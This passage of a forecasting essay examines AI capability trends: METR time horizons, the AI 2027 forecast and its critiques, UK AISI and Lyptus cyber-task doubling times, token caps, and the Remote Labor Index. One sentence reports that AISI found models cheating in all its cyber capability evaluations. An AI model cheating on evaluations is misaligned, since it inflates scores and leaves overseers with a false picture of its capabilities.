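Here *k*, *λ* and *φ* are positive constants, and compute for experiments grows in step with compute for training. If algorithms improve at a constant rate, as they must have done if compute and horizons both grew at constant rates, the right-hand side can't change. That requires A^φ to grow exactly as fast as C^λ, so the growth of *A* is λ/φ times the growth of *C*. Substituting this into the first equation gives

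growth of H = a · (1 + λ/φ) · growth of C

If compute then doubles half as often, the horizon eventually does too, so a horizon that had doubled every seven months would double every 14 months.

The paper applies its model to OpenAI's projection of its own future compute, in which growth slows. In that scenario, AI reaches a one-month (167-hour) horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than it would if the trend simply continued. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes in February 2026. Reaching one month from there takes about seven more doublings, which would last until early 2030 at one doubling every 207 days. A seven-year delay would move that to 2037.

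The conclusion depends on steady growth, but the horizon began growing faster soon afterward. When the horizon was doubling every 207 days, or about 1.8 times a year, frontier training compute was growing fivefold a year, or 2.3 doublings. At the November 2026 doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon doubles 3.3 times a year, so training compute would have had to grow about 21-fold a year to keep the two growth rates in proportion. Instead, GPT-6 Astra used only about twice as much as Grok 4 had a year earlier. OpenAI's total spending on computing, which includes experiments, is also growing far too slowly, at about threefold a year.

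Horizons therefore grew faster over this period than the model's strict proportionality allows. This makes the seven-year delay look too long, but it doesn't show that slower compute growth would be harmless. The model describes growth once it has settled down, and a new training method can raise horizons for a year or two without changing the long-run relationship.

The model also assumes that AI doesn't speed up the research that improves it. But according to Newsroom America, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Researchers at both organizations were also quite unsure how to interpret much of what Anthropic withheld.

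A doubling of research speed would roughly account for the fall in doubling time from seven months to 3.6, but the timing fits poorly. Growth already seemed to be speeding up among the models of 2024 and early 2025, when the best horizons were around an hour or two. AI's help with research may explain why growth has stayed fast, but probably not why it first sped up.

### Reinforcement learning and the predicted slowdown

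The other leading explanation is reinforcement learning, in which models practice solving problems. It is now the main part of post-training for reasoning models. Companies used so little compute for post-training until late 2024 that they could then increase it enormously without much effect on their total budget. Post-training compute could therefore grow much faster than compute as a whole.

The speed-up is concentrated in the areas where this explanation predicts it. Epoch AI notes that the measures where it finds faster progress mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies have focused their reinforcement learning. METR's tasks are of the same kind.

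Progress in 2025 was less dramatic than a simple version of this explanation would predict. By August, companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, and several had completed training runs much larger than GPT-4's. But ryan_greenblatt saw no very large jumps, and estimated that METR's doubling time had fallen from 185 days in 2024 to around 135 days for the year so far.

The explanation also implies that the fast period will end. Suppose a company begins with 1% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining and increases it tenfold each year. After two years the two are equal. From then on, compute for reinforcement learning can't keep growing tenfold a year unless the company's total compute grows almost as fast. The LessWrong post predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 because reinforcement learning would by then take up a sizable fraction of companies' compute.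 The S-curve paper put the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026, which implies a similar slowdown.

The slowdown hasn't appeared so far. November's doubling time of 3.6 months is close to the rates that prompted the forecast. This is evidence against a slowdown early in 2026, but only weak evidence against one that began in the summer, because a few recent models falling below the trend barely change the slope of a line fitted to a year or more of models, and METR changed its tasks at the same time. The forecast also covers all of 2027, which is still to come.

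The easy increases in reinforcement learning compute may not have ended yet. Outsiders can't tell, because AI companies don't routinely publish how they divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. If time horizons start to grow more slowly in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether reinforcement learning has reached its limit or growth in total compute has slowed.

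## AI 2027's projection of ever-shorter doubling times

Moss's quadratic curve makes each doubling of the time horizon quicker than the last. A well-known forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), had used a more extreme version of that idea the year before. Published on April 3, 2025, it described month by month how AI might advance to superintelligence by the end of 2027. In its scenario, the leading company builds a "superhuman coder" in March 2027, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for this, but their median estimates were later. Daniel Kokotajlo's was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2030.

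### How the model extends the horizon

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) set out the calculations behind the date. The simpler of their two models starts from the 80% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 15 minutes in March 2025. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months by judgment rather than by fitting a trend, choosing a value between METR's seven-month long-run trend and the faster recent rates.

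Lifland and Jurkovic then allowed for three kinds of growth. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, 45% that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and 10% that each would take 10% longer. Jurkovic's figures for the same three cases were 50%, 40% and 10%.

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the doublings last 4.5, 4.05, 3.65 months and so on. The table compares this with a constant doubling time.

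| Doublings | 80% horizon | Months needed, constant doubling time | Months needed, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 minutes | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 hour | 9 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 8 hours | 22.5 | 18.4 |
| 10 | 256 hours | 45 | 29.3 |
| 20 | 262,000 hours | 90 | 39.5 |
| 30 | 268 million hours | 135 | 43.1 |

The last column is approaching a limit. If the first doubling takes t₁ months and each later one takes *d* times as long as the one before, the time needed for *n* doublings is

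t₁ · (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

When *d* is less than one, dⁿ shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings take a total of t₁ / (1 − d) months. With t₁ = 4.5 and d = 0.9, that is 45 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite horizon in December 2028.

The forecast depends on the curve only up to the horizon that a superhuman coder would require, which nobody knows. Jurkovic's median estimate was a month and a half of work, and Lifland's was ten years. Starting in March 2025, the accelerating curve reaches Jurkovic's threshold in August 2027 and Lifland's in April 2028. A curve with a constant doubling time reaches them in December 2028 and April 2031.

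The full simulation draws most of these numbers from wide ranges. It adds about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies may have better models than they have released. It also assumes that AI increasingly speeds up AI research, so even the "exponential" case accelerates over calendar time. Both forecasters got a median of 2027 from this model, with 80% intervals of 2025 to 2039 for Lifland and 2025 to 2033 for Jurkovic.

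### Why doublings might get shorter

Lifland and Jurkovic gave two reasons in April 2025 for projecting ever-shorter doubling times. The first was that METR's recent doubling time was about half the long-run one, though they noted that it was based on few data points. They also thought that going from one-month to two-month tasks was a smaller step for people than going from one-day to two-day tasks. If AI is similar, doublings should get easier as the time horizon grows.

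The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario, developed the case further in December 2025 in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. Its main argument is that the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially if companies ever build an AI that is better than people at coding tasks of every length. If such an AI succeeds at least 80% of the time however long the task takes people, its 80% horizon is infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity.

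Another argument is that very short tasks depend mostly on specialized knowledge, whereas long ones depend on planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes. These general skills apply to almost every long project, so an AI that improves at them should improve on many long tasks at once.

Both arguments are more convincing for horizons of months or years than for the horizons measured so far. The *Response* accepts that growth could stay close to exponential until AI is near the point where the horizon becomes infinite, but considers this less likely. Lifland also checked the 10% figure by estimating from personal experience how much harder it is to go from one hour to four hours than from one week to four weeks, among other comparisons. These estimates implied that the model accelerated too soon, because doublings would shorten by about 7% each between hours and weeks, and by about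 30% each between weeks and years.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, published a critique of the model and its code. The critique showed that many curves fit METR's data, which had only 11 points. Two curves with three adjustable parameters each fit almost equally well, but by 2030 one reaches an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

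The projection also depends heavily on the 10% figure, which Lifland and Jurkovic had used in every accelerating simulation without allowing for error. If each doubling is 5% shorter than the last, the curve reaches infinity in September 2032. At 15%, it does so in September 2027. A year of data isn't enough to tell which rate is right. After 12 months, the accelerating curve gives a horizon of 115 minutes and the constant one gives 95 minutes. That difference of about 20% is far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for a single model. After 24 months, the curves differ by a factor of nearly four.

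The starting horizon, by contrast, has no effect on when the horizon becomes infinite, because it does not appear in t₁ / (1 − d). A model that starts with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would still reach an infinite one in 45 months. The *Response* answers that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, since the ease of each doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. That is a sensible way to use the curve, but it means that the starting horizon and the first doubling time have to be chosen together, and the original model didn't link them.

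titotal also found that a graph on the scenario's website, which other authors had shared as its prediction, did not come from the model. Its caption described doublings that got 15% easier each time, not 10%. The AI Futures Project agreed that it should have used a real output of the model, and later discovered a further mistake. The code had shortened each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon instead of each doubling of the horizon itself. As a result, the published curve rose too steeply in 2025, although it ended up in a similar place by early 2027.

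The most important correction was to how much AI speeds up research. Lifland's simulation started with a speed-up of 1.1 times and reached 8.5 times when the superhuman coder arrived. Lifland had meant to calculate the halfway speed-up by taking the geometric mean of the gains above one (0.1 and 7.5) and adding one back, which gives 1.87. The code instead took the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. Fixing this alone made the median date nine months later.

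Corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, along with a few smaller improvements, moved Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman coder in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project did not abandon faster-than-exponential growth, and now thinks its original 45% probability for such growth was too low. The 27-month shift is large but well inside Lifland's published interval, which extended to 2039.

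### Grading the predictions for 2025

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compares the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. For each quantity it estimates a pace, which is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed in the scenario. If a quantity doubles twice in a year in the scenario but only once in reality, the pace is 50%.

In AI 2027's scenario, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence lasts from the beginning to the end of 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would begin 32 months after publication and end after 51, so it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

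| Prediction | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, from a starting score of 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The SWE-bench result was the clearest miss in the table. The best model gained 2.5 percentage points when the scenario had it gaining 13.

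METR's 80% horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the April 2025 model, one typical of the simulations that produced a superhuman coder in March 2027. It was growing only 0.66 times as fast as the curve in the faulty published graph. The close match with the central trajectory is weak evidence for the model's claim that doubling times keep getting shorter, because curves with shrinking and constant doubling times are still close together after ten months.

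Overall, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. That figure is an average across categories of prediction, which comes to 58% to 66% depending on the type of average. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category because seven of the 15 were about compute, where progress was mostly on schedule, and they didn't want compute to dominate the result. That is reasonable, but the choice of average then affects the result about as much as any single outcome does.

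A pace can mislead, as it does for research speed-up. That category scored only 17%, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore close to their old estimate for the beginning of the scenario. The calculation counted this downward shift of the whole line as slow progress.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August 2026, raised the overall figure to between 70% and 90%, depending on the measures and the average used, with 75% as the working estimate. Research speed-up still lagged far behind the other categories, for the same reason as before. The least accurate prediction was for public salience, as a survey showed no rise in the attention people paid to AI. Among the scenario's descriptive predictions, the early-2026 chapter on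 coding automation had held up well, but the mid-2026 chapter had not. For example, China hadn't merged its AI projects into one national effort.

The rise from 65% to 75% doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up. The new grading left out some older compute predictions and the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the big miss on SWE-bench. It also scored public and internal research speed-up separately.

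### The horizon in late 2026

A longer lead time tests the accelerating curve better. METR's 80% horizons have been four to ten times shorter than its 50% horizons, so the 50% horizon of roughly 40 hours in November 2026 corresponds to an 80% horizon of probably four to ten hours.

A time horizon that starts at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes and doubles every 4.5 months reaches six hours by November 20, 2026. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it reaches 15 hours by then. So Lifland and Jurkovic chose a good initial doubling time, close to the 135 days that ryan_greenblatt estimated for 2025, but the data so far don't require any acceleration. Because the tasks changed and the horizon estimate is so rough, the data don't rule out a mild acceleration either.

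The trajectory that matches the scenario's dates fares much worse. It reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. That is at least 12 times the November estimate, and at one doubling every 3.6 months the gap would narrow by only about a quarter before the year ends. This was the trajectory whose pace had looked almost exactly right in February. (It was never the median forecast, since it comes from the simulations with an unusually early superhuman coder.)

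### From time horizons to research speed

The forecasters changed their expectations several times. In December 2025 they replaced the original model with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which moved their median for full coding automation three to five years later, mainly because it treated AI's contribution to research differently. The milestone also changed from a superhuman coder to a slightly less demanding "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

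| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attributed the April change mainly to METR's data. Because of the new task set and newly tested models, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, that change alone shortens his forecast by about six months.

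By August they were relying less on time horizons, because nobody could say what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. Disagreements about faster-than-exponential growth also led to very different dates. They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of one means no benefit, so they assumed that uplift minus one grows exponentially.

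Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift is two, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from one to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

This method avoids the argument about infinite horizons but still relies on a short window. In surveys, Anthropic's staff reported that their uplift had risen from 1.25 to four in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Adjusting for an unusually strong model at the end of that period gives 3.5 months, and Kokotajlo chose five partly to defer to colleagues. With the other inputs unchanged, a doubling time of two months would move the projected arrival of the automated coder up to spring 2027. The current uplift is just as uncertain. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as something like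 a lower bound, and starting there would delay the projected arrival to 2030.

The third method fits company revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimates how much revenue a company with an automated coder would earn. Kokotajlo was struck that the methods based on horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date. The agreement is less impressive than it seems, because the same person chose the inputs for all three, and the forecasters said they might have favored values that confirmed their views.

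### The November 2026 update

METR's assessment of research at Anthropic then changed the forecast more than any earlier evidence had. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the assessment as finding that AI capabilities at the company were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Eighty percent of one doubling is a speedup of about 1.7 times.

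Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a speed-up of 1.7 was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November.

All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. A company would choose such an AI over a team of the world's best human researchers, which makes it a harder milestone than an automated coder. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also sees a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

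They checked the date in several ways. Extending self-reported gains in researchers' productivity gave mid-2028. Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gave late 2027, and a straight-line extension of AI's research judgment gave a similar date. When they kept only the simulations from their own model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, the median was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 made the forecast later, because it ruled out many simulations in which the speed-up was growing even faster.

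These results depend heavily on about a year of progress at one company, and METR's range for the total acceleration is wide. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, still considers the report strong evidence for earlier automation if taken at face value, because AI is further along than expected and improving faster. Davidson is less sure what it implies about progress after automation. Even fully automated AI research might not keep accelerating if each improvement adds too little research effort to produce the next one with the same amount of compute.

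By November, research speed-up, one of the scenario's two main indicators, was ahead of schedule, though it had been one of the scenario's weakest predictions in August. The other indicator, METR's time horizon, had fallen far behind the trajectory it had matched almost exactly in February.

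## The UK AI Security Institute's doubling time for cyber tasks

METR's tasks are mostly software engineering. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023 to test advanced AI, applies METR's method to cybersecurity. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Two models released that spring had time horizons well above even the faster trend.

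### How AISI measures cyber horizons

AISI calls its task set a "narrow" suite because each task tests a specific skill in a small, self-contained setup. A model succeeds by retrieving a hidden piece of text, so scoring is automatic. The full suite has 96 tasks, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and AISI uses 70 of them to compare new models with old ones. Of these, 18 require only a general technical background and 8 require at least ten years of cybersecurity experience.

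AISI explains in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) how it calculates the doubling time. It timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then estimated each model's 80% time horizon from the results, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and fitted an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date.

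Each attempt can use at most 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. This cap keeps results comparable over time but also lowers them.

### From eight months to 4.7

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* published the eight-month doubling time in December 2025. The 50% horizon had risen from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI called eight months an "estimated upper bound", so it already thought growth might be faster.

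The February estimate covers only the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. Doubling every eight months means growing 2.8-fold a year, while doubling every 4.7 months means growing 5.9-fold. Some of the difference comes from new models and some from starting the window later. The task lengths may also have changed, since the December figure used only experts' estimates. It isn't clear how much each of these factors contributed.

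Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed in April 2026. AISI reported that the two models had substantially exceeded both trends, and that it couldn't tell whether these results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, several of them AISI's own, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025 (90% interval three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five). If each model was as far ahead on AISI's tasks as on this index, the curve with a 4.7-month doubling time was too low by a factor of 2.8 for Mythos Preview and 1.6 for GPT-5.5.

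Exceeding both trends is less remarkable than it sounds, because they had little time to diverge. If two curves start at the same level in November 2025, and one doubles every eight months and the other every 4.7, the faster one is only 36% higher by April 2026.

### Leaving out one model at a time

AISI checked whether its 4.7-month estimate depended on any single model by leaving out each model in turn and refitting the curve. The resulting doubling times ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months. This check is useful for a short window, where one unusual model can change the slope of the trend, as the two AlphaGo systems did in the data on training compute.

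The range of 4.1 to 5.0 months is not a confidence interval, however, and a proper interval would be wider. The jackknife, a standard method for turning such omissions into a standard error, uses the formula

SE = √( (n − 1)/n · Σ(bᵢ − b̄)² )

where *n* is the number of models, bᵢ is the slope without model *i*, and b̄ is the average of those slopes. AISI's slopes run from 2.40 to 2.93 doublings a year. With six or more models, a spread that wide implies a standard error of at least 0.34, whatever the slopes in between. A 95% interval for the doubling time would therefore run from 3.7 months or less to 6.4 months or more.

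The check also can't detect an error that affects every model, because all the refits use the same tasks and the same token cap.

A more precise slope would hardly have helped predict Mythos Preview's horizon, because the model came out only about two months after the February estimate. In two months, a horizon grows by 34% if it doubles every 4.7 months and by 40% if it doubles every 4.1 months. Both are far too little to explain a horizon almost three times as long as the curve predicted. Either progress jumped or the measurement was off, and refitting the curve to older models can't predict a jump or a measurement error.

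If it was a jump, the forecast depends on whether the jump lasts, as it would in a random walk, or fades as progress returns to the fitted line.

### Six long tasks

AISI can't say precisely how far above the trend the new models are, because its suite has too few long tasks. Only six tasks take experts eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and AISI has few human timings for any of them. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the token cap. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the cap.

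Mythos Preview's horizon therefore depends heavily on the assumed shape of its curve, as the newest models' horizons did on METR's tasks. AISI estimates the uncertainty by resampling the tasks and attempts 1,000 times. But no resample can include a failure on a long task, because the original data has none, and the upper ends of the error bars are very high.

Even for a weaker model, six tasks would give only a coarse measurement. A model that always solves five of them and always fails the sixth has a success rate of 83%, which drops to 67% if it always fails two. One badly estimated or unusually easy task can therefore move a model across the 80% threshold in this group.

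The result also depends on which version of a model AISI tests. After AISI first evaluated Mythos Preview, it received a newer checkpoint (a version saved later in training) that did better on AISI's cyber tests. The two versions share a name but would be different points on the chart.

Cheating could affect the scores too. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If newer models cheat more often and some of the runs in which they cheat count as successes, the trend will look too steep.

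### How the token cap changes the slope

AISI found that extra tokens rarely changed the results of older models, because those models lost track of what they were doing or couldn't recover from mistakes. More recent models can make good use of a larger token budget, so a cap on tokens now matters much more.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of inference compute on 71 of AISI's cyber tasks, with five attempts per task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarizes this and related work, reports that about 8% of the tasks were solvable only with 10 million tokens or more. The tokens needed rise roughly in proportion to the time a task takes people. A one-minute task takes an AI agent thousands of tokens and an hour-long task takes millions, so a cap of 2.5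 million tokens mainly removes successes on longer tasks. There are large exceptions, including the eight-hour tasks that Mythos Preview solved within the cap.

The cap of 2.5 million tokens shortens the horizons of newer models more than those of older ones, which flattens the trend. For models released in the year before the summer of 2026, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months with the smaller budget, it doubles about every 2.9 months with the larger one.

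The token budget has an even larger effect on the horizons themselves. For the best models, AISI estimates an 80% horizon of roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The difference is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at a doubling time of 4.7 months.

These numbers are rough. A 14-hour horizon is longer than any task in the suite, and AISI had said in May that horizons became impossible to calculate without the cap. A capped horizon of only two hours for the best models is also hard to reconcile with Mythos Preview solving every task of eight hours or more under the same cap. The July estimates come from a separate analysis, so joining them to the May series to calculate a growth rate would be a mistake.

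Part of the gain from a larger budget may also come from extra tries. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, the model was told whether it had succeeded and could continue if it hadn't. This is reasonable for tasks where success is obvious, but it makes the results a poor guide to performance on tasks without such feedback.

The right limit on computing per attempt depends on the question. A low limit shows what a model can do for little money, while a high one comes closer to what a well-funded user could achieve. Forecasters can't describe the growth of "cyber capability" with a single doubling time unless they also state the limit.

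### Lyptus Research's estimates

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, ran a separate study with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. It found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The 50% horizon rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 to about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, with a budget of two million tokens. That rise amounts to 8.5 doublings in seven years, or one about every 9.9 months, which is almost exactly the long-run rate.

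| Estimate | Models covered | Success threshold | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Early 2023 to mid-2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | Late 2024 to early 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Lyptus Research | 2019 to early 2026 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| Lyptus Research | 2024 to early 2026 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |

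Both organizations find much faster growth in the more recent window. Lyptus's finding is good evidence that the speed-up doesn't depend on AISI's particular tasks, because Lyptus used different ones, including public benchmarks such as CyBench and CyberGym. The recent doubling times are also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculates from METR's software data since late 2024. But the studies share METR's method and test many of the same models, and AISI and Lyptus set similar token limits, so their agreement can't rule out an error from any of these.

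Lyptus also found that the measured horizon depends on the token budget. Raising the budget from two million to ten million tokens lengthened GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. At a doubling every 5.7 months, that is equivalent to ten months of progress, although the model itself did not change. Lyptus concluded that it was probably still underestimating the pace.

An earlier estimate shows how much the measured time horizon depends on the test. Results from June 2025 in Peters's *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025) gave a doubling time of about five months and a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models. At about the same time, AISI put the 50% horizon at over an hour. Peters gave each model only one attempt per task and relied heavily on AI assistance to estimate how long the tasks take people, which may explain some of the tenfold gap.

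Extending Peters's curve to February 2026 gives about 18 minutes, a tenth of what Lyptus measured. The five-month doubling time was close to the later estimates, but using the curve to predict when AI would manage a three-hour task would have given a date about 16 months too late.

### Since May 2026

Cyber capability has kept advancing quickly, but AISI doesn't seem to have published a newer doubling time for the capped series, so the evidence since May doesn't show whether capability is doubling faster than every 4.7 months.

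Anthropic's next Mythos model, Claude Mythos 5, came out in June and was only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tests. On one benchmark of complete simulated operations, Epoch AI lists scores of 36.7% for Mythos 5 and 29.2% for Mythos Preview. A modest gain is about what the old trend would predict for two months. The spring jump lasted, since Mythos 5 didn't fall back towards the old trend line, but there was no second jump. That fits a single lasting jump better than a permanently faster rate, although one model is very weak evidence.

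AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long sequence of steps, provide stronger evidence of continued progress. In May, the newer version of Mythos Preview completed a range called The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. AISI estimates that this range would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI then built harder ranges. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that those two models had solved the hardest range so far in every completed run. AISI tested them with their cyber safeguards disabled and described the results as a "rapid advance" since April.

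AISI doesn't use the ranges to estimate time horizons, and these results would be hard to turn into a growth rate. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while its successors succeeded in every completed run. That change could come from a very large improvement, or from a small one if the task was just beyond the earlier model's ability.

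## Forecasts of benchmarks scored in percent

Most AI benchmarks measure the percentage of tasks a model completes. Unlike time horizons or training compute, these scores can't exceed 100%, so an exponential trend fitted to them can't continue past the date when the fitted curve reaches 100%.

### Little more than one doubling left

On the Remote Labor Index, that date is close. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark from 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed, including product designs, animations and floor plans. The median project had taken 11.5 hours. AI agents get the same brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

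In October 2025 the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. The record later rose to 4.2% with Claude Opus 4.6 and to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. (Some early reports, such as 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), gave 16.1% for Fable 5, because US export controls had interrupted its evaluation after 218 projects.)

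That is four doublings in just over a year, or roughly one every three months. The score can double only 1.3 more times before it reaches 100%, which at the same pace would happen by early March 2027.

Even the three-month figure is uncertain, because a score of 2.5% means only six of 240 projects passed. If the projects are a random sample of such work, the first agent's true pass rate could have been anywhere from about 1.2% to 5.3%, which would put the doubling time between 2.4 and 4.2 months.

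The testing conditions changed too. The first agents could spend at most $30 on each project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. By July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second AI agent also now criticized each draft as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved the results, so part of the rise comes from better use of the models.

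Human evaluation is slow and expensive, but replacing it with an AI judge would have distorted the trend. The Center for AI Safety built such a judge and tuned it to match the human verdicts on four earlier models, which had a combined automation rate of 3.3%. The judge then put GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while human evaluators put it at 6.3%. The judge's figure is almost two and a half doublings above the earlier models' rate, and the human figure is less than one doubling above it.

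Converting the scores into a time horizon would remove the ceiling, but the Center for AI Safety found that this doesn't work here because models do no worse on projects that took professionals longer. There is therefore no project length at which their success rate falls to 50%.

### The logistic transform

Forecasters usually transform percentage scores before fitting a line to them. They divide the share of tasks a model completes, *p*, by the share it fails, which gives the odds of success, and then take the logarithm:

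logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit is 0 at 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 3.9 at 98%, and it has no upper limit. A straight line through the logits becomes a logistic S-curve when the scores are plotted in percent. The odds double at regular intervals while the score levels off. The curve is symmetrical, so going from 50% to 98% takes as long as going from 2% to 50%.

On the Remote Labor Index, the odds of automation rose from 1:39 in October 2025 to about 7:10 in November 2026, doubling every 2.6 months. If the odds kept doubling at that pace, the automation rate would reach 67% in early March 2027 and 90% in late August. The exponential for the rate itself reaches 100% in early March.

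A curve that levels off at 100% isn't guaranteed to forecast better than an exponential. An exponential fitted only to the scores from October 2025 and July 2026 would have predicted 39% for November, and a logistic curve fitted to the same two scores would have predicted 33%. The actual score was higher than both, so the exponential was closer.

The formula above also assumes that a perfect model would score 100%. If some tasks are impossible or have wrong answer keys, the ceiling *L* is lower and the transform becomes ln(p / (L − p)). For a score that rises from 20% to 60% in a year, the forecast for the following year depends on the ceiling.

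| Assumed ceiling | Forecast a year later |
|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 90% | 84% |
| 80% | 77% |

All three curves pass exactly through both scores, so the data can't show which ceiling is right. The choice matters less early on. For a score that has risen from 2% to 10% in a year, ceilings of 100% and 80% give forecasts of 38% and 35%. (Multiple-choice tests also need a floor, since a model that guesses among four answers will get about 25%.)

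The logit transform magnifies noise near 0% and 100%. With *n* independent tasks and a score of *p*, the standard error of the logit is about 1/√(n · p · (1 − p)). For 240 projects, the standard error is 0.41 at a score of 2.5% and 0.13 at 41.3%. Ordinary least squares would weight both scores equally, although the first is about three times as uncertain on the logit scale.

### A two-step forecast for early 2026

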